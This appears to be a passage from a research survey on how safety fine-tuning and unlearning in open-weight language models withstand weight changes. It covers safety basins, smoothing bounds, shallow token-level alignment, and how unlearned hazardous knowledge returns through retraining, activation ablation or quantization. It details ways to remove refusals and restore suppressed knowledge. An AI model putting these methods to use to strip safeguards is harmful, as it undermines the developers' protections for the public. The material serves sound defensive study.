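Even so, tolerance to noise does imply some protection against every possible change of the weights, including the worst. Chen and colleagues derive it from randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed to protect classifiers against manipulated inputs. Instead of a single model, it considers the average score of many copies, each with fresh random noise added to its weights. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p₀ is the average score before fine-tuning, then after any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a distance Δ, the average score is at least

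Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Δ/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula requires only that the score lies between 0 and 1, so it holds however the attacker chose the change.

Chen and colleagues' main example is the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, with σ = 0.003 and p₀ = 0.9. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, the guaranteed score is Φ(1.28 − Δ/0.003). It falls to 0.5 when Δ is 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004.

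| Distance moved | Guaranteed average safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 (their brief fine-tuning on harmful requests) | Practically 0 |

With about 7.6 billion weights, the noise has a typical length (σ√d) of about 260. The model keeps nine tenths of its safety score after a random move of that length, but the guarantee against a chosen move falls to one half at 0.004. Spread evenly, a move of 0.004 would change each weight by about 0.00000005. Chen and colleagues list the guaranteed distance as 0.01 rather than 0.004, but even that is a seventh of the distance their brief harmful fine-tuning moved the weights.

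The bound is so weak because the noise spreads its length over billions of directions. The noisy copies of the original model form a cloud of points in weight space, and the noisy copies of the fine-tuned model form the same cloud shifted by Δ. Where the clouds overlap, they contain the same models with the same scores, so the two average scores can differ only to the extent that the clouds don't overlap. The clouds differ only in the direction of the shift, and each is only about 0.003 wide in any single direction. The noise's length of 260 comes from combining 7.6 billion tiny deviations at right angles to each other, which doesn't widen the cloud in the direction of the shift.

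This is the best bound anyone could prove from the same measurement. If a flat boundary 0.0038 away from the model separated all safe models on the near side from all unsafe ones on the far side, about 90% of the model's noisy copies would be safe, as in the example. Moving the model 0.0038 straight toward that boundary would make half of its noisy copies unsafe. A smoothed score of 0.9 can't rule out this case, so the guarantee has to allow for it.

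Better measurements would help only a little. If the smoothed score were 0.999 instead of 0.9, the guaranteed distance would rise to about 0.009. The guarantee would cover the harmful fine-tuning, at a distance of 0.071, only if the model kept a safety score of 0.9 under noise of about 0.055 per weight. That is about nine times the noise that reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero.

Chen and colleagues expect the guaranteed distance to grow with model size because it is proportional to the width of the basin. They also cite theory that, for extremely wide networks, the weights have to move less to learn something new as width increases. In the limit, all fine-tuning might fall within the guaranteed distance, though they accept that current models are nowhere near that limit. The basin nearly doubles in width from 7 to 32 billion weights, but this would raise the guaranteed distance only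 to about 0.008.

The guarantee also falls short for open-weight models because it covers the average over noisy copies, while an attacker runs a single model without added noise. The developer could add noise once and release the result, but the attacker would then see the noisy weights before choosing how to change them. The proof assumes that the change doesn't depend on the noise, so it doesn't cover this attack.

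Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning can usually go much further than a distance of 0.004 without harming safety, because it rarely follows the worst direction. But the direction depends on the fine-tuning data, which an attacker chooses.

### Why tolerance alone can't lengthen the attacker's route

An attacker needs the model to stay useful, so they have to avoid the directions that most damage its general ability. In the example with a million weights, only ten directions are sharp for general ability, which leaves 999,990 others. If the safeguard's boundary is nearly flat and unrelated to those ten directions, the result by Fawzi and colleagues suggests that avoiding them multiplies the length of the shortest route to the boundary by √(1,000,000/999,990), an increase of about 0.0005%. A defender would want the safeguard to fail only along directions that also ruin the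 model.

A simple argument about sets shows what more tolerance can and cannot do for the defender. Let U be the set of all weight settings that give a usable model, and S the set of all settings where the safeguard works. The attacker is looking for a setting that is in U but not in S. Let D be the distance from the released weights to the nearest one:

D = the smallest ‖θ′ − θ‖ among all θ′ in U but not in S

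Now suppose that U grows while S and the released weights θ stay the same. The attacker keeps every earlier target and may gain new ones. The nearest target can't be further away than before, so D either stays the same or shrinks.

If a safeguard fails at a distance of 3 along some direction, but the model breaks at 2, an attacker finds nothing usable in that direction. If the model becomes more tolerant and works up to a distance of 5, the attacker can get a usable model without the safeguard just past 3. Extending the tolerance to 10 doesn't change that distance, although it leaves more room for imprecise changes. The defender gains only if the safeguard's limit moves too, for example from 3 to 6, so that the attacker has to go twice as far.

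This does not prove that tolerant models are easier to attack, because whatever made a model more tolerant may also have enlarged S. Larger models might be an example, since in the Qwen2.5 models that Chen and colleagues tested, the safety basin widened with size, as the other basins did. That result is for random directions, however. They also found a fine-tuning direction along which the safety basin was much narrower than along the direction of harmless training, while general knowledge held up equally well along both.

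A solution can also be close to the current weights but hard to reach by training. In the toy model with two weights described earlier, gradient descent never leaves the point (0, 0), although a complete solution is only about 1.4 away. A defence could therefore increase the number of training steps an attack needs without increasing the distance the weights must move.

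## How firmly does safety fine-tuning hold when the weights move?

Safety fine-tuning survives large random changes to the weights, but very small, deliberately chosen ones can undo it. Chen and colleagues recount that in 2023, Qi, Zeng and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Small weight changes in most directions don't undo safety fine-tuning, although results like this had suggested that a small change in any direction would.

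### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They picked a random direction, scaled it layer by layer to the size of the model's weights, and moved the weights along it in steps, up to a relative change of 50% either way. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and recorded the attack success rate, the percentage of requests it did not refuse.

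In all four models, the attack success rate barely changed near the released weights, then jumped farther away. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

A model just outside the basin can still be useful to an attacker. Llama-2-7B wrote fluently up to a relative weight change of about 40%. At 25% in one direction, it solved an arithmetic problem and began to answer a request about spreading computer viruses. At 25% in the opposite direction, it refused that request but failed the arithmetic. At 50% in either direction, it produced nonsense. The test checks for typical refusal phrases and counts nonsense as a successful attack, so part of the "unsafe" region consists of broken models. But the basin had a similar shape when a separate language model judged the answers.

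To compare models, Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE. If S(α) is the attack success rate after a relative change α, then

VISAGE = the average of 100 − S(α), for random α between −0.5 and 0.5 with S(α) below 100

The last condition excludes every point where the model refuses nothing, so VISAGE measures the depth of the basin but is largely unaffected by its width. A model that refused every request up to a 10% change in its weights and none beyond that would score 100, and so would a model that did the same up to 40%.

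The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. An earlier version of Mistral-7B scored 74 with its default prompt and 21 without it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the prompt out.

Peng and colleagues present VISAGE as a way to predict the risk from fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin. They fine-tuned two models on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B with a VISAGE score of 85 and Vicuna with a score of 73. After ten examples, the attack success rate on 520 requests was 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama did slightly better each time, but both models had lost nearly all their protection.

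### Long moves in one direction, short moves in another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, asked whether the basin is equally wide in all directions. They defined the alignment direction as the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training. They took harmful directions from models they had fine-tuned on harmful data, then measured how far each model could move before it became unsafe.

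| Model | Tolerated move, alignment direction | Tolerated move, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. They also found that the harmful directions are almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, and conclude that moves at right angles to it are the dangerous ones. But something more specific than being at right angles must make a direction harmful. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, including the random directions in their own comparison. Peng and colleagues had already found that models tolerate long random moves.

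### When safety fails and the other abilities stay

Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The benign direction was the developer's own update for handling very long texts. The ordinary direction came from training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions whose content differs from the original training data. The adversarial direction came from ten steps of training on AdvBench. They then moved the weights along each direction by increasing amounts, as they had along random ones.

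The model behaved much as it did under random noise when its weights moved along the benign direction. The basin was narrower and steeper along the ordinary direction. Safety collapsed quickly along the adversarial direction, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. The model had learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is".

The paper's plots show that adversarial fine-tuning removes the safeguard and leaves the rest of the model working. This is more worrying than the abstract's description of it as a move along nearly worst-case directions that degrades the model's capabilities. In the plots, a move along the true worst-case direction makes every ability fail at once, so an attacker would be left without a useful model.

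The gap between where safety fails and where usefulness fails along the attacker's direction therefore matters more than the overall width of either basin. If safety fails long before usefulness, widening both basins only makes the attacker move the weights further. An average over random directions, such as VISAGE, does not measure this gap.

Researchers have suggested three possible reasons why safety separates so easily from other abilities: safety fine-tuning changes only the first words of an answer, it occupies a small part of the weights, and the model drifts back towards its behaviour before safety training.

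### Only the first words

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that when a model refuses, the first refusing token is typically among the first 20 tokens of its answer. It cites another that safety fine-tuning changes the probabilities of early tokens much more than those of later ones. The paper then tested answers that already began with harmful text, and the model continued them more often when that text was longer.

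Lyu and Cai (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the pattern to language models' tendency to continue a text consistently. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest of the refusal is already likely, so safety training has little to change after the opening. When harmful text appears in the middle of a refusal, the same tendency makes the model likely to continue the harmful text.

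This explanation fits the separation well. An attacker who wants to change only a few opening words needs only a tiny change to the weights and has no reason to alter the model's arithmetic. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses the same idea to protect a model. It compares the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions, selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains those tokens during later fine-tuning.

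The explanation describes the model's answers better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a clear internal signal of harmfulness persists throughout an answer. If the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through the answer, the model acts on this signal and refuses. Without the marker, the signal no longer controls what the model writes after the first few words.

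### A small part of the weights

Another explanation is that safety depends on relatively few weights or directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact.

If safety occupies so few directions, harmless fine-tuning ought to miss them. Springer and colleagues argue that it may miss them at first, but that the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path towards them. Suppose that a path starts with no movement in the sensitive directions but accelerates into them at a constant rate γ. After training time t, it has moved ½γt² in those directions. If their curvature is λ, the safety loss has risen by about

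½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety can seem stable and then fail suddenly. A defence that only blocks the sensitive directions at the start of training would not prevent this. The result holds for early training and depends on conditions that real models meet only roughly, such as a starting model already optimal for safety.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature using the Fisher information, a substitute for the Hessian that can be calculated from the gradients of the model's log probabilities. The sharpest direction in each part of the network held 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. By another count, though, the difference was not large, with about 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science questions.

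Safety training had also made the model much flatter for refusals, with the largest curvatures falling to about a hundredth of their earlier values in most layers. This gave little protection against fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, which raised attack success rates from near zero to as much as 85.7% and lowered accuracy on science questions by about 10%. In the last layer, one component became 11.2 times as sharp for refusals but only 1.2 times as sharp for science questions. The formula from Springer and colleagues may explain why flatness helped so little. Damage grows with the fourth power of time, so a hundredfold reduction in λ lengthens the time to a given amount of damage only by a factor of about 3.2.

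Some of the measured change in sharpness may be a result of the lost safety, not its cause. The gradient for a token is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and the Fisher information depends on the square of the gradient. If the probability of a refusal drops from 0.99 to 0.9, this alone can raise the measured curvature a hundredfold. But it would not explain why the rise occurred only in the last layers. Guo and colleagues also swapped internal activity between the safe and fine-tuned models, and found that the last layers largely determined whether the model refused. Signs of refusal still built up inside the fine-tuned model, but signs of compliance grew stronger.

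These results don't show that the weights contain a separate region for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. They kept only the part of a later fine-tuning change that lay along the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Compared with keeping the same number of random directions, this made models more harmful after harmful training, but it also made them more useful after useful training. The difference was sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, against about 3.55 for random directions.

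Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, and removed the part of the weight change along the main safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. The directions of harmful training also overlapped more with those of useful training than with those of safety training. They conclude that the safety directions are good for learning in general and not specific to safety.

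*LSSF* (2026), by contrast, reports that adding a few main components of a safety update makes a model safer without much effect on its general abilities. Both results can hold if a few directions are enough to strengthen refusals but other kinds of training also use those directions. A defender could then make a model safer with little loss of general ability, but could not remove the harmful part of someone else's fine-tuning without losing useful learning.

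### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a language model to springs joined end to end. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on vast amounts of text, is a stiff spring, and safety training, with far less data, is a soft one. When later fine-tuning pulls on the chain, the soft spring stretches most. In their theory, the change in behaviour on a dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

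|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

If the pretraining data D₁ is a thousand times as large as the safety data D₂, the safety behaviour changes a thousand times as much as the behaviour learned in pretraining. This would explain why refusals disappear while knowledge from pretraining survives. But the theory assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas an attacker fine-tunes on new data alone.

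To test this idea, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss may also have been lower simply because answers from earlier versions are easier to learn.

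In the other test, which is more relevant to tamper resistance, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. In similar experiments, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reversing the training quickly returned models to their baseline, however long the first round had lasted. More safety training of the same kind does not seem to make the safety last.

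Fine-tuning can return a model's behaviour to its earlier state without reversing the weight changes made by safety training. *LoX* (2025) proposes something close to a reversal, that fine-tuning harms safety by counteracting the main directions of the safety update. But Yang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost at right angles to the safety update as a whole.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may only partly return a chat model to its pretrained behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless instructions, then measured the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of the original chat model and the pretrained model. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. After training on the most damaging examples, it was 0.14 from the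 chat model and 0.51 from the pretrained one. After training on gentler examples, it was 0.06 and 0.68. The damaging examples pulled the model towards the pretrained one, but it remained much closer to the chat model.

### Accidental and deliberate loss of safety

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training, but the size of the loss varies widely. Guo and colleagues saw attack success rates of up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while Yang and colleagues measured a harmful score of only 2.4% after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmless news items. The studies used different models, training settings and tests, so no single figure describes the risk.

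*DataShield* (2026) describes methods that reduce the loss of safety from fine-tuning by freezing the weights most important for safety, restoring them afterwards, constraining training or filtering the data. A lower learning rate may also help. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at rates above 0.00005.

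Bach and colleagues filtered the data by the size of each example's gradient. Large gradients often come from examples with very short answers, which clash with the chat model's wordy style. They chose 3,000 of 15,000 harmless examples in different ways and compared attack success rates after training on each selection.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
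| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Choosing the smallest gradients preserved safety even better than choosing middling ones, but lowered scores on the new tasks by about one to two points. Selection may matter less in very short training runs. Guo and colleagues chose 100 examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety, and the choice made little difference to how much safety was damaged.

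Lost refusals are also easy to restore. Guo and colleagues brought them back with a few safety examples. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without any training. Safety examples also help when added during fine-tuning. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the attack success rate stayed at 0.2% for Llama-2-7B and 1.3% for Vicuna. On their map of weight space, the Llama model had remained inside the safety basin.

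Yang and colleagues constrain the training itself. They add a penalty to the loss for the part of the weight change that lies at right angles to the alignment direction:

loss = task loss + λ · ‖part of ΔW at right angles to the alignment direction‖²

The penalty probably works partly by shrinking the weight change as a whole, since nearly all directions are at right angles to any one direction. It still worked well when Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned to classify news on data that was one-fifth harmful. The harmful score was 6.0% with the penalty and 46.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the penalty only slightly reduced accuracy on the news task. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers could impose the penalty on customers it does not trust, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

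## Why does unlearned knowledge come back after a little training?

In experiments, models often regain most of their unlearned knowledge after very little training, sometimes on text that doesn't contain it. If unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, only training on that knowledge should bring it back.

There are three possible explanations. The first is suppression, where the knowledge is still in the weights and unlearning only stopped the model from expressing it. The second is partial erasure, where some of the knowledge is gone but what remains helps the model relearn the rest quickly. The third is fast learning, where the knowledge is completely gone but a capable model learns such facts quickly whether or not it once knew them.

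Accuracy can rise after training on the forget set because the knowledge was only suppressed, because it was partly erased, or because the model learned it again quickly. To rule out fast learning, researchers can use training data that doesn't teach the tested facts, so that any right answers must come from what was already in the weights. If the data does contain the facts, they need to give the same training to a second model that had never seen them. If the unlearned model recovers the facts faster than the second model learns them, it had kept some of the knowledge. Suppression and partial erasure are harder to tell apart, but nearly complete recovery from data that could not have rebuilt the knowledge points to suppression.

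### Training on part of the forget set

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used some of the removed data to recover the rest. They made Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors by gradient ascent. They then chose one book by each author and retrained the model on questions about the authors that never mentioned those books. Before unlearning, the model completed a list of one author's books with "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning it wrote "Tensor Law", and after retraining it wrote "Le Petit Sultan" again. The missing titles came back in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning was brief, and less often when it was long. Retraining for more than 40 steps made recovery worse.

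In a similar test, Hu and colleagues retrained an unlearned Llama-2-7B on excerpts from the Harry Potter books, leaving out every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger". The unlearned model had named "Emily" as the character who campaigns for house-elves, but after retraining it named Hermione Granger.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary refusal training using DPO. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise. NPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and makes them less likely than they were in the original model. DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on a handful of samples.

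| WMDP-Bio accuracy | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 samples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The test has 1,273 questions, and five samples can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of them, so most of the recovered answers must have been in the model already. Unlearning was not clearly better than refusal training, since the model with RMU recovered more than the one with DPO. NPO resisted recovery best, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

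### Training on related public text

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. Hu and colleagues therefore picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that none of this text directly answered a test question. They then asked the models 70 questions without answer options, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after retraining on the background text.

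Hu and colleagues also unlearned Zephyr-7B with LoRA, which changes the model less. The original model's rating was 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered it to between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. These ratings probably overstate how much knowledge returned. The judge rated the general quality of each answer, and in the example they print, the unlearned model wrote garbled text. Training on any ordinary prose might have made it fluent again.

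A toy experiment shows that retraining on related text can bring back unlearned words the text does not contain. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They retrained it on lists cut off just after "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed. When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three repetitions it reached 23% after 17 steps, and with one it stayed at zero. They attribute this to unlearning making each token less likely but leaving the associations between tokens in place, so that relearning "Anthony" also makes the model produce "Mark" again.

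In this experiment, recovery depended on the content of the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while lists of women's names did so in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%. The later BLUR benchmark paper also concluded that text closer in topic to the forget set brings back more of the unlearned knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained models for one pass over each dataset, so they got more steps on the larger datasets. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result at any point in training, general text about wizards produced nearly as much recovery as text about Harry Potter, and so did meaningless *Lorem ipsum* filler. They measured recovery as word overlap with the original model's answers, which may also rise when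 a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again.

They propose that similarity of form matters more than similarity of topic. To test this, they made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining on two kinds of data. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored no names, however long it ran, while a few steps on the second set restored them.

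Unlearning mainly made the model forget the opening of each answer, a phrase like "The full name of the author is". It raised the loss on this phrase more than on the name itself. Training on questions with the same wording restored the opening, and the model then produced the name. Refusals that depend on the first few words have a similar explanation.

If this is right, varying the wording during unlearning should remove the names themselves. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the same attack recovered no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, averaging 0.31 on the retain set, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing. But the model had learned the names through fine-tuning, and facts learned that way may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

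### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates recovering hidden knowledge from learning it anew. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

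I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the date should have ended up with weights that look no different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by an attack:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with the release date of Pac-Man.
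2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157. Four groups form the set T, which the attacker gets, and the fifth is the set V, which the attacker never sees.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

Since T contains no information about V, a model that answers V well after retraining on T must still have had the answers in its weights. Retraining can bring them out because the same unlearning hid both sets, and reversing it for one tends to reverse it for the other. The facts were written as plain sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

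Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They considered only unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the retain set. Retraining lasted up to six passes over the 628 facts in T, and they kept the best result. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

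For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods on the years of events, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Retraining restored much of the accuracy on the unlearned event years even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

The recovery rate counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing would score 25% on average, so the model would still have recovered most of its advantage over guessing, about 79%.

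The test also needs a check that T does not reveal V. Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for random names and took a model that had never seen them. After training on T, its best score on V was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also tried the test on knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and did the unlearning only in the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

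The one clear exception also came from the birthdays. When Llama 3 8B learned them by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is about what the never-trained model scored. These two methods may have removed the facts, but the test can't prove it, because it could miss facts that unlearning had hidden separately, each in a different part of the network. The result also needs repeating with other data, because retraining did recover the birthdays in an earlier version of the dataset, which contained some duplicate names. If the result holds, tests on invented facts, such as TOFU, overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining.

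### Unrelated data, or no training at all

Fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set used by Łucki and colleagues undid most of the unlearning, and 1,000 samples undid all of it for every method, though the set contained no hazardous material. They call this data unrelated, but a retain set for this purpose includes subjects like general biology. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used less closely related data in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. They used NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP, which lowered its accuracy on the biology questions from about 65% to 26%. They then fine-tuned it on up to 600 school mathematics problems or news articles, and some of the hazardous knowledge returned.

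Pal and colleagues mainly studied how much data unlearning needs. Training for longer on a random 5% of the forget set worked about as well as using all of it, although in some cases the knowledge then returned faster. With RMU, even a list of the forget set's key terms was enough to produce most of the drop in accuracy. The list doesn't state any facts about those terms, so it is hard to see how training on it could erase particular facts. More likely, the model learned to stop working properly when the terms appear.

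Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without changing any weights. At each layer, they compared the internal activity of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions and found the main direction in which it differed. They then removed that direction from the unlearned model's activity as it ran. For a model unlearned with RMU, this raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score. This is the clearest evidence for suppression, because one direction per layer can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

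For NPO, the same procedure raised accuracy only to 45.1%. This could mean that NPO partly erased the knowledge, or that it suppressed the knowledge in a way that takes more than one direction to undo. The complete recovery after training on 1,000 harmless samples favours suppression here too.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by two questions: does the lost knowledge come back, and does other knowledge suffer? If E is the model's accuracy on a set of data, the loss from unlearning and the loss that remains after relearning are

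Δᵤ = E(original) − E(unlearned)

Δᵣ = E(original) − E(relearned)

Forgetting is reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero, and irreversible if Δᵣ stays large. It is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on both the forget and retain sets.

| | Other knowledge survives | Other knowledge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Relearning restores the forget set** | Common after a single request to unlearn | Occurs after many requests |
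| **Relearning fails** | The goal, with one apparent case | Occurs after many requests, and ruins the model |

Xu and colleagues made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code in a single request. One method combined gradient ascent on this forget set with a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities on the retain set close to the original ones. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the forget set then raised it to about 77%. Recovery was quick, but the training data contained everything the model had to recover, so the result doesn't rule out that the model quickly learned the material afresh.

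Xu and colleagues also simulated a developer who receives up to 100 unlearning requests one after another. With some methods, accuracy on both the forget and retain sets collapsed, then recovered after brief training. A model that seems ruined may still contain nearly everything it knew. They suggest that a small change near the output can spoil the answers while leaving the earlier layers intact. Only further training helped these collapsed models; rounding the weights, clever prompts and worked examples did not.

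The model recovered the knowledge fastest when retrained on the forget set, and more slowly with retain data or unrelated text. This would happen if the forget set reteaches some of the knowledge while the other data only uncovers what is still there, but the forget set may just be better at reversing the suppression.

"Irreversible" here is relative to the attacker's training budget. Xu and colleagues allowed the attacker no more training data than the forget set contained, and a longer attack might succeed. They describe their one case of lasting, harmless forgetting as only seemingly irreversible. They showed that the recovery time in that case exceeds a certain limit, which is useful but weaker than showing permanent removal.

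### Recovery through rounding

People who run open-weight models often round the weights to save memory, which can accidentally restore unlearned knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, using news articles and the Harry Potter books as forget sets. With unlearning methods that also protect the model's usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to four bits. One model's retained knowledge of the Harry Potter books rose from 13% to about 89%.

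Rounding replaces each weight w by the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block being rounded. If max|w| is 0.08, the step Δ is 0.01 with four bits and 0.000625 with eight. Suppose unlearning has raised one weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318.

| | Original weight | Unlearned weight |
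|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0312 | 0.0318 |
| Eight bits | 0.03125 | 0.031875 |
| Four bits | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With eight bits the two weights still differ, but with four bits they are the same and the unlearning update has disappeared. If this happens to most weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original, which still has the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlearning updates are usually small because developers don't want to damage the model. Three popular benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while the original training of Llama 3 8B used 0.0003.

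The idea that rounding erases small updates doesn't fully explain why the knowledge returns. A weight just below a rounding boundary will cross it after even a tiny update, and then it moves by a whole step. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an update of 0.0006 will push about 6% of them across with four bits. Those weights each move by 0.01, so the average change across all weights is still 0.0006. Rounding therefore turns a small, even update into a patchy one with the same average. The knowledge must return because the patchy update no longer suppresses it.

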